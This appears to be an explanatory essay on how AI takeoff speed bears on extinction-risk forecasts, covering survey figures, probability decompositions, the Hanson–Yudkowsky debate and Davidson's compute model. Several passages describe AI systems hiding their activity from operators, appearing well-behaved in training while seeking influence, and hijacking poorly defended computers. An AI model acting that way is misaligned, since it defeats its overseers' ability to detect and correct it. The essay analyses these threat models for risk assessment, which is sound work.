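# How takeoff speed shapes extinction risk forecasts for advanced AI

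## What takeoff speed and extinction risk forecasts measure

Extinction risk forecasts for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and public commentators publish these forecasts, and their figures run from far below 1% to above 90%. They also disagree about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI capabilities rise from about the human level to far above it. On a common view, a transition lasting months would leave people far less time to notice and correct a dangerous system than one lasting decades. If that view is right, a forecaster who expects a fast takeoff should also give a higher risk.

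It is hard to establish how much of the spread in extinction risk forecasts comes from takeoff speed. Most studies collect forecasts of when AI will reach some level, or how far it will have advanced by a fixed year, rather than how fast takeoff will be. The risk figures also refer to different disasters with different deadlines.

### Takeoff speed, timelines and the pace of progress

A takeoff is the transition between two levels of AI capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the clock time a transition of this kind takes. His fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one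 decades or centuries, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of competing usages.

Other people use the same words differently. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% now. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be an economic upheaval, and it could easily fit inside the few years that Bostrom would call moderate. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but he is known as an opponent of fast takeoff because he rejects the idea that one AI project would outstrip the rest of the world.

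Some writers say "slow" when they mean smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because AI starts contributing to AI development earlier. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* gives an example of a takeoff that is quick but doesn't require a sudden jump. The researcher Tom Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

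The calendar time between two capability levels is probably the most useful of these senses for extinction forecasts, because it is the time developers and governments have to react. Some critics of Bostrom would rather count the alignment work people still have to do, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, which is separate from takeoff speed. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect AGI in 2035, but Anna expects superintelligence in 2036 and Ben expects it in 2055. They have the same AGI timeline, but Anna's takeoff lasts one year and Ben's lasts twenty. Carla expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence in 2036. She and Anna would give the same answer to a survey question about how capable AI will be in 2040, although Carla's takeoff lasts eight years.

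That survey question measures how far AI advances by a fixed date, which mixes timelines with takeoff speed. Much of the best recent forecasting work measures the same thing. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presented respondents with three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. The moderate scenario lies in between, and all three describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses similar scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress.

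That 23% is the forecast chance of rapid progress by 2030, not of a fast takeoff. An expert who expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence a week later would give that almost no chance, despite holding about the most extreme view on takeoff speed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also includes separate questions about when AGI and the rapid scenario will arrive, but these don't measure takeoff speed either.

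### Who makes the forecasts

Four groups supply most of the forecasts. AI researchers answer large surveys, usually in a short sitting. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy, though that record covers horizons of about two years or less and mostly geopolitical and economic questions. Domain experts are participants recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk, such as AI, nuclear weapons or biosecurity. Individual commentators, including company heads and well-known scientists, publish their own estimates, informally called P(doom), often without a definition or a time limit.

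None of these groups has a track record on human extinction. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can do with rare or unprecedented events. Forecasts also depend on who is recruited. Their study grew out of a 2022 tournament of superforecasters and domain experts. About 42% of those experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. (A reader quotes these figures from the tournament's report in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.) This doesn't make the experts wrong, but they may be a less neutral sample than the word "experts" in a headline suggests.

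### Which disaster, and by when

The 2022 tournament counted any fall of the human population below 5,000 as extinction. It defined a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which includes extinction and also futures in which people survive with no say over what happens to them.

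Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but existential and global catastrophes only partly overlap. A plague that killed 15% of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. An AI takeover could be an existential catastrophe without counting as a global one if it killed nobody. A forecaster can therefore give a higher probability to either existential or global catastrophe without contradiction.

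The same forecasters give very different figures for different outcomes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. For the AI experts, the figures were 12% and 3%. The date matters even more. The superforecasters' extinction figure for 2030 was 0.0001%, 3,800 times smaller than the one for 2100.

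Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but Hadshar warns against comparing the two directly because Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome and a period that runs to 2120. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, but nobody can work out how much from the two numbers alone.

People who repeat such figures also often omit which causes of extinction the forecast covers and what the forecaster had to assume. The tournament's median domain expert put extinction by 2100 at 6%, but that figure covers every cause, not just AI. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that assumption.

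Looser definitions of catastrophe produce higher estimates still. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts for whom a catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The panel's percentages should not be compared directly with extinction forecasts, because a million deaths is less than 1% of the toll that the tournament's threshold requires, and the financial criterion can be met with no deaths.

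Even the format of a question can change estimates by more than the groups differ from one another. Members of the public who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. Discussing this result, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who know the subject or are used to small probabilities. That seems likely, but a much weaker effect could still shift an estimate tenfold.

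### Splitting a risk estimate by speed

Once the outcome and the deadline are fixed, there is an exact way to relate takeoff speed to risk. Divide the possible futures into those with a fast takeoff and those with a slow one. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | fast) × P(fast) + P(catastrophe | slow) × P(slow)

where the upright bar means "given". This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any forecaster whose beliefs are consistent. The numbers that follow are invented.

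Anna thinks a fast takeoff carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a slow one 5%, and she gives a fast takeoff a 30% chance. Her total risk is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.095, or 9.5%. Ben agrees with both conditional risks but gives a fast takeoff only a 5% chance, so his total is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0575, or 5.75%. The 3.75-point difference comes entirely from their disagreement about takeoff speed. It equals the 25-point gap between their chances of a fast takeoff multiplied by the 15-point gap between the two conditional risks.

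As long as Anna and Ben agree on the 20% and the 5%, their total risk estimates must fall between those two figures, however much they disagree about speed. Disagreement about speed alone could produce a spread from under 1% to over 90% only if all the forecasters agreed that a slow takeoff is nearly safe and a fast one nearly always fatal, which would be surprising. If someone thinks both kinds of takeoff are equally dangerous, that person's risk estimate does not depend on speed.

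Usually people disagree about both things. Let Carla put the risk at 60% for a fast takeoff and 10% for a slow one, with even odds between them. Her total is 35%, which is 25.5 points above Anna's. One fair way to split the difference is to value each disagreement at the average of the two forecasters' other numbers:

- The speed part is the 20-point gap in their chances of a fast takeoff times the average extra risk from a fast takeoff. Anna's extra risk is 15 points and Carla's is 50, so the average is 32.5, and the speed part comes to 6.5 points.
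- The danger part weights their 40-point disagreement about fast takeoffs by the average chance of one (40%), and their 5-point disagreement about slow takeoffs by the remaining 60%. That gives 16 + 3 = 19 points.

About three quarters of Anna and Carla's disagreement is about how dangerous AI is at a given takeoff speed. If Anna adopted Carla's view of takeoff speed and changed nothing else, her estimate would rise only from 9.5% to 12.5%.

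Karger and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to economic forecasts. They asked for the probability of each of their 2030 scenarios and for predictions under each one, which let them separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. Experts' long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about the economic effects of capable AI. The forecasts covered outcomes such as growth and employment, so the finding doesn't automatically apply to extinction, but it is a good reason not to assume that disagreement about extinction risk is mainly about speed.

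The identity's categories must also cover every case, including those where AGI never arrives or arrives after the deadline. Anna's numbers might all assume AGI by 2100. If she thinks that is 80% likely and sees no AI risk otherwise, her 9.5% becomes 7.6%. Timelines affect the total through this extra category, which is one reason they are easy to confuse with takeoff speed.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

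A conditional forecast is a probability given that something else happens, and a forecaster who learns that a takeoff was fast can infer more than its speed. The difference between Anna's 20% and 5% is therefore not necessarily the effect of speed alone, and slowing a takeoff down would not necessarily remove 15 points of risk.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains the problem in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death a little at best. Wealth is a confounder here, a third factor that influences both the condition (vitamin D levels) and the outcome (death). Statisticians write P(A | B)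 for the chance of A after someone observes B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A after someone brings B about. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same case against markets earlier.

Competition, regulation and the difficulty of alignment could each affect both takeoff speed and extinction risk. For example, a fast takeoff may be more likely when rival companies or states are racing and no government steps in. Suppose such a race is under way in 90% of fast takeoffs and 15% of slow ones, and suppose the risk is 22% with a race and 2% without, whatever the speed. A forecaster who believed all this would report a 20% risk given a fast takeoff and a 5% risk given a slow one, the same numbers as Anna's. But speed has no effect on risk in this example, so slowing the takeoff without changing the race would not reduce the risk.

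The bias can also make speed look safer than it is, as it would if governments let developers go fast only after alignment had proved easy.

Hanson, who has long promoted conditional markets for making decisions, disputes *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in its comments. He argues that traders and decision-makers should use the same kind of conditional, but takes no position there on which kind. The disagreement is mostly about markets that guide decisions. A survey about AI doesn't directly guide any decision, and its respondents are saying what they would expect if they learned that progress had been fast.

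In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the risk of global catastrophe roughly five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The institute claims only that such scenarios help to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists alike said that faster progress raises risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But the institute did not ask them to hold competition, regulation and the difficulty of alignment fixed while they varied the pace, so the fivefold figure may include the effects of all three.

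## Arguments that faster takeoff raises or lowers the risk

Forecasters who link takeoff speed with risk mostly reason that a faster takeoff would give people less time to adapt. Writers on AI have debated this reason and several others since at least 2008. Some think a fast takeoff is far more dangerous than a slow one, some think both are about equally bad, and some worry that attempts to delay AI would make the eventual takeoff faster.

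### Where the arguments come from

The idea of a runaway takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

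Good's premises imply a feedback loop but don't determine its speed. Each round of redesign might take an afternoon or a decade, and each improvement might make the next one easier or harder. Good also didn't treat speed as a danger. He thought the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote him often leave out that condition. They also leave out his opening sentence, where he says human survival depends on building the machine early.

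Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, tied speed to danger much more directly in a late 2008 blog debate with Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" means an AI improving its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky compared research to a bond. If an investor spends the interest each year, total earnings grow linearly (dy/dt = m), but if the investor reinvests it, they grow exponentially (dy/dt = my). Computing power was already growing roughly exponentially while the human brains doing the research stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected steeper growth once the improving computers did the research themselves.

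Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement would either peter out or run away, because a gentle takeoff would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. But if an AI's capability y grows according to dy/dt = yᵃ, a wide range of rates allows a gentle takeoff. Capability becomes infinite in finite time when a is above 1, but for any a between 0 and 1 it keeps growing indefinitely at a slowly falling percentage rate. Yudkowsky's other reason to expect suddenness doesn't depend on the equation. He thought an AI could abruptly gain hardware by renting it or by hijacking badly defended computers. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas he imagined an AI spreading onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

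Hanson's main counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never took over anything. Hanson argued that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community rather than inside one project. At a live debate in 2011, he still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and said somebody ought to be working on it. He disputed the likelihood of a takeoff by a single project more than its danger.

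Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned this dispute into a general framework. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on takeoff, gives his basic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Progress accelerates when optimization power, the effort that goes into improving the system, grows faster than recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. This could happen once the AI supplies most of the effort. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a slow takeoff leaves people time to adapt. In a fast one, he warns, "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," so the outcome depends on preparations already in place.

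*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls the fastest takeoff scenario absurd because scientific and engineering projects don't run on timescales of hours or days, though it allows that human-level AI might change this somewhat. That seems a fair objection to a takeoff over a weekend, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff over several months, and most of the dangers below would still apply.

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" argued that before anyone has incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have slightly worse AI that would transform the world almost as much. The economy and the balance of military power would therefore be changing rapidly well before superintelligence arrived. On this view, people would see the danger coming, researchers could experiment with safety methods, and policymakers could start to respond. But Christiano expected this to take only a few years, and he thought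 an unprepared world could easily fail.

Yudkowsky rejected the second premise in a series of comments on the essay in 2021. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment that humans have but less than a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He also noted that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, broke the trend in Go performance with only a small amount of new technology. He expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ended abruptly. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems useful at every step. That reply is more convincing for abilities that customers pay for than for an ability such as deceiving one's operators, which nobody is trying to sell and which matters much more for safety.

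### Why a fast takeoff could be more dangerous

The argument from lack of time has its clearest statement in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). It has four premises:

1. Advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. The faster things change, the less control people have, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
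3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in them.
4. If people don't keep steering the future, it will probably be bad for them.

AI Impacts compares a fast takeoff to driving with no time to react, when even perfect brakes don't help. It also lists objections. Deliberate steering may never have done much to keep civilisation alive, and the same argument would seem to condemn many other technologies. The most serious objection is that AI will also help people detect and respond to dangers faster. If threats and defences both move ten times faster, people are no worse off, except where a defence includes a step that only people can take.

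Parliaments debate, regulators consult and states negotiate at a pace that has little to do with computers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that decisions will come due much faster than human institutions are designed to handle, leaving no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. The European Union's AI Act moved at an ordinary pace, entering into force in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. That is most of the length of the takeoff that Davidson predicts. According to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the Act still does not directly address human extinction. Governments can act within weeks in an emergency, as they did with the lockdowns of 2020, but only once they recognise the emergency.

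Another argument is that developers can safely test their alignment methods only on systems too weak to overpower them. Critch and Krueger (2020) observe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that methods that work on present systems but fail on more powerful ones could create a false sense of security. If AI advances in small steps, developers can find out at each step which methods have stopped working, but after a large jump they have to rely on methods that nobody has tried on such a strong system.

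In this argument, the size of the steps matters more than the calendar time. A five-year takeoff could still contain one jump past everything developers had tested, while a six-month takeoff could consist of fifty small improvements with a quick test after each. Yudkowsky adds that even small steps may not help. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason. The technical difference between the two might be a few hours' work, yet developers would learn almost nothing about the second from testing the first. If he is right, a gradual takeoff gives developers less useful practice than it seems to.

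The third danger is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to overpower all others. *The Intelligence Explosion*, a summary of Bostrom's ideas, describes how in a fast takeoff the first system to reach superintelligence may gain this advantage before anyone can react. The risk depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If takeoff lasts three months, the leader has superintelligence three months before the rival begins its own takeoff, but if it lasts five years, the rival is nine tenths of the way through when the leader finishes.

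Hanson doubted that an early lead in AI would be decisive, because the advantage of moving first had shrunk with each major transition in history. The first humans displaced their competitors almost completely. When farming spread, he estimated, about half of the change came from farmers taking over territory and half from neighbours copying them. The regions that industrialised first gained a still smaller advantage, because they depended on trade and others could imitate them. Hanson attributed the trend mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects were an exception, since each wrote its own code and had no practical way to exchange what its systems had learned, so improvements would stay inside the project that made them.

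That was a reasonable description of AI research in 2008, but it is much less accurate now. Developers routinely build on models that other organisations have trained and released, and Druzin and colleagues cite two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that challenged the American leaders. This supports Hanson's side, at least while companies have reasons to publish and sell their work. A project that believed it was close to a decisive lead might stop publishing and selling.

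A decisive advantage would lead to disaster only if the winner were misaligned or served people who would abuse the power. Yudkowsky said during the debate that a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it neither killed people nor ordered them around. Someone optimistic about the leading project might even prefer a fast takeoff, because an aligned AI would then have only humans to outmatch. In a slow takeoff, it might have to compete with misaligned AI systems already in use.

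The last argument is about warning events, harmful AI incidents short of catastrophe that could prompt protective action. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote in 2021 that if little time passes between the first significant warnings and highly capable AI, researchers and decision-makers have less chance to act on the evidence. A fast takeoff may also produce fewer warnings, since AI systems would spend less time at the stage where they can do serious harm but can't yet take over. Warnings lower the risk only if an incident happens, people interpret it correctly, and they finish responding in time. Takeoff speed directly affects the first and third conditions, while the second depends more on politics and on how clear the incident is.

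### How a slow takeoff could still end badly

Christiano is the best-known defender of the view that takeoff will probably be slow, but he doesn't think a slow takeoff is safe. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that people could, over a period of years, lose control. He thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but he writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years."

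The first is a gradual drift. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly, and many of the things people want are hard to measure. A company can count how many voters its messages persuade, but not how many it has helped to make a good choice. As AI takes over more decisions, society gets better at pursuing measurable substitutes, such as profit instead of value to customers, or a low number of reported crimes instead of safety. People correct these substitutes until the system grows too complicated for them to reason about. A state that tries to stop falls behind economically and militarily. Many people will be getting richer in the meantime, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

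The early steps of Christiano's argument are plausible because institutions already behave this way. Its weakest premise is probably that people eventually become unable to correct the substitutes. AI might also get better at helping people judge things that are hard to measure, and the argument holds only if that help arrives too late or has the same fault.

His second path ends more suddenly. Training may produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would perform well in training because that is how they gain influence, and tests for good behaviour would partly select for systems that are good at appearing well behaved. Such systems could be useful for years while the economy, the police and the armed forces came to depend on them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off a chain of failures that people couldn't recover from. Christiano didn't claim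 to know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he found it very plausible that it would by default.

The first path could leave everyone alive but powerless, while the second might kill huge numbers of people. A forecaster who thinks the first path is likely could therefore assign a slow takeoff a high existential risk but a low extinction risk.

A slow takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up, so more groups may end up with dangerous systems, and the pressure to cut corners may last longer. If ten developers each had an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The real risks would not be independent, since developers copy each other's methods, including faulty ones. But slowness could still add to the danger in this way, contrary to the argument about decisive advantage.

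*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people might be more careless in a slow takeoff, because researchers may take each small step without looking carefully at the risk. It compares a fast takeoff with the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, and with the particle collider at CERN. Each had a single moment of danger that people could examine beforehand. The essay guesses that people would halt such a project if the case against it was clear and hard to refute. However, it calls its examples very limited, and both projects went ahead. A fast takeoff might also lack an obvious threshold, since a developer could start one without knowing it.

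More time doesn't guarantee more warnings, and people may ignore the ones they get. Christiano notes that if developers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alarm anybody before the disaster. Yudkowsky expects that when an AI avoids behaviour its operators dislike, they will be pleased, when they should be asking whether it has learned to avoid detection. He also points to Covid, when regulators kept working slowly and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. He makes the example sound too one-sided, since many governments took drastic action within weeks, but it does show that the response can be patchy even when a danger is visible to everyone and grows fairly smoothly.

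### The view that speed hardly matters

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central claim is that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The claim does not specify a takeoff speed. Yudkowsky expects a sudden end, but his reasons for pessimism would mostly also apply to a gradual takeoff.

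Yudkowsky's 2021 comments show why he thinks extra time would not help much. If the operators of an early system notice that it is hiding things and stop to fix it, he expects them to fail. If they refuse to continue, he expects somebody else to continue instead. In his view, a longer takeoff then prolongs the period in which nobody solves the problem and nobody can stop everyone else.

A simple model shows when speed matters and when it doesn't. Let N be the time people need, once takeoff has begun, to make advanced AI safe, and suppose that they fail whenever N is longer than the takeoff. Compare a takeoff of one year with one of ten years. The extra risk from the fast one is

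P(failure | fast) − P(failure | slow) = P(1 year < N ≤ 10 years)

In this model, takeoff speed makes almost no difference to the risk estimate of someone who thinks alignment will take three months, because people would succeed at either speed, or of someone who thinks it will take fifty years, because they would fail at either speed. For someone who gives a 40% chance that alignment will take between one and ten years, the faster takeoff adds 40 percentage points to the risk. Takeoff speed therefore matters most to people who think alignment is difficult but possible within a few years.

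Yudkowsky and Soares are at the pessimistic end. Someone with similar views might put the risk at 97% for a fast takeoff and 94% for a slow one (invented numbers), so becoming certain about the speed would change their overall estimate by at most three points. The model leaves out a good deal. In a slow takeoff, for example, N might be shorter because researchers would have better systems to study, or people might waste the extra years. But the model helps explain how someone can think a fast takeoff is very likely and still not think that slowing it down would save anyone.

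### The overhang argument

According to the overhang argument, delaying advanced AI could make takeoff faster, so delay might not be safer even if a slower takeoff is. An overhang is a stock of unused resources, usually computing power, that AI could use as soon as someone finds the right methods. Yudkowsky described one in 2008, when he thought chips had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think.

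Delaying AI development can add to the risk if three premises hold: computing power keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful during the delay, more computing power lets advanced AI improve faster once it arrives, and a faster takeoff is more dangerous. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out related reasoning, which it treats as close to the view at OpenAI. It claims that slow, continuous takeoff is safer, that such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time beforehand. The last claim is necessary because bringing AGI forward leaves fewer years to prepare before takeoff.

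Pausing AI research gives people more time to prepare, but it could make takeoff faster if computing power keeps improving. As a rough example, if research stops for ten years while computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a dollar will buy 32 times as much computing power at the end. Yudkowsky once guessed that an AI of middling efficiency might need 10,000 times as much computing power to improve itself ten times as fast. If speed always grows with the fourth root of computing power, as in that guess, the 32-fold increase makes takeoff about 2.4 times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted four years then lasts about 20 months. The pause adds 120 months before takeoff and removes 28 months during it, so it is a mistake only if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 4.3 months beforehand.

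That might be true, since researchers during a takeoff would have powerful systems to study and AI assistants to help them. But it isn't obvious, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed relation between computing power and the speed of self-improvement. If self-improvement sped up in direct proportion to computing power, the four-year takeoff would shrink to six weeks. People would lose nearly all of those four years, so each lost month would need to be worth only about 2.6 months of preparation.

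One reply, from a reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, is that overhangs are one-off events and that AI has probably used up the ones Bostrom described. A company that already trains its models on all the chips it can buy has little computing power in reserve. Another reply, to the first premise, is that chip makers build much of their newest hardware because AI companies want it, so a delay that reduced this demand would also slow the growth of the overhang. The argument is therefore strongest against a pause that stops a few developers from training models while everyone else keeps building data centres, and much weaker against a delay that also limits chips.

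### Which premises people could check

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and some of the evidence could arrive before superintelligence does.

| Premise | Argument it belongs to | What people could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Defences speed up less than threats | Loss of control through speed | How long developers and governments take to find and fix AI failures as systems improve |
| Safety methods fail on stronger systems | Untested methods | Whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next |
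| A leader can keep its improvements to itself | Decisive strategic advantage | The months between the first system to reach a given ability and the second, from a different developer |
| Slightly weaker AI already transforms the world | Christiano's slow takeoff | Economic growth and the use of AI in the years before AGI |
| Serious incidents lead to protective action | Warning events | What developers and regulators change after real incidents, and how quickly |
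| Spare computing power makes takeoff faster | Overhang | How much faster AI research goes when researchers get more computing power |

None of these measurements would settle its argument alone. For example, a short gap between leading developers today could widen if AI began to do most of the research. Christiano's premise is the easiest to test in advance, because he and Yudkowsky disagree about what the world economy will look like before the dangerous period begins. But a year of ordinary growth is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky, since both would expect ordinary growth while AI is still far from the critical level.

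Other premises are much harder to check. Whether a future without human steering would be bad is partly a question of values. The premise that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares is that alignment methods will fail on the first system able to overpower its makers, and developers have no safe way to test this directly. They can safely compare each model with the one before it only while none of the models is strong enough to take over.

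## Models of how fast takeoff could be

Since 2023, several groups have tried to estimate how long a takeoff would last. They model how money, chips and researchers produce better AI, assume that AI does a growing share of the research, and calculate the time between two capability levels. Their central estimates are often a few years, with a sizeable chance of less than one year. These estimates depend heavily on how much AI research speeds up as AI improves, and the most direct evidence on that dates from 2026.

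### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson published an influential takeoff model in 2023, while he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy. He defines takeoff as the period between when AI can do 20% of the economy's work and when it can do all of it. Because this definition is based on what AI can do rather than how much companies use it, slow adoption doesn't lengthen the takeoff.

Davidson measured all AI systems by effective compute, which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles. His best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though Astral Codex Ten gives his range as ten times to a billion times. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses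 as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that the gap is narrow, but it may be wide given that computers became superhuman at some tasks long before they could attempt others.

Developers cross the gap by spending more on training, buying better chips and finding better algorithms. When Davidson wrote, computing power per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency in image recognition was doubling every 10 to 16 months. He expected spending to jump once investors realised how much AI mattered, which he guessed would happen around 2034. In 2023, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten already thought that date was far too late.

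Davidson also modeled AI automating part of AI research. He estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, this feedback shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. A three-year takeoff would require average growth of about 22-fold a year.

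Some research tasks may still need people, and Davidson represented this with a standard formula from economics. In its simplest form, with people and AI given equal weight,

research output = (½ × AI labourᵖ + ½ × human labourᵖ)^(1/p)

where p measures how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. Davidson used −0.5, a value from comparable parts of the economy. With that value, even unlimited AI labour raises output only fourfold, because everything waits for the human half. If people carried a tenth of the weight, the ceiling would be a hundredfold.

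Davidson ran the model many times with random values for its 16 main parameters and about 50 minor ones. He then gave his own probabilities, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, and described them as still changing and not robust.

| Takeoff lasts less than | Davidson's main estimate | Counting only AI research tasks | If AGI needs far less compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
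| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

His main estimate includes the possibility of a sudden jump in capability. If progress is continuous, he puts the chance of a takeoff lasting under a year at only about 15%.

Counting only AI research tasks makes takeoff look slower because the measured period starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by the time it could do 20% of all tasks, research would already be moving quickly.

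The last column shows that timelines and takeoff speed are linked in this model. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ calculations. If the median were 10³¹, AGI would arrive sooner, and developers could cross the remaining gap largely by using more of the world's existing chips for training. Someone who comes to expect AGI earlier should therefore usually expect a shorter takeoff too.

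One of Davidson's rough calculations shows why the next step, from AGI to superintelligence, could take less than a year. He assumes that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He also assumes that ideas will be 100 times harder to find by the time of AGI, so a doubling would then take 4 million. But the chips that trained the AGI could run about 100 million copies of it, which would do 4 million researcher-years of work within a month.

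### The condition for a software-only explosion

This calculation covers only the first doubling. Later doublings could come faster, because better software lets the same chips do more research, or slower, because each new improvement is harder to find.

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and doubling software efficiency doubles how much research AI does per month. Each doubling of efficiency then requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but AI does that research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates without new hardware. Forecasters call this a software-only intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than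 the last and the acceleration fades.

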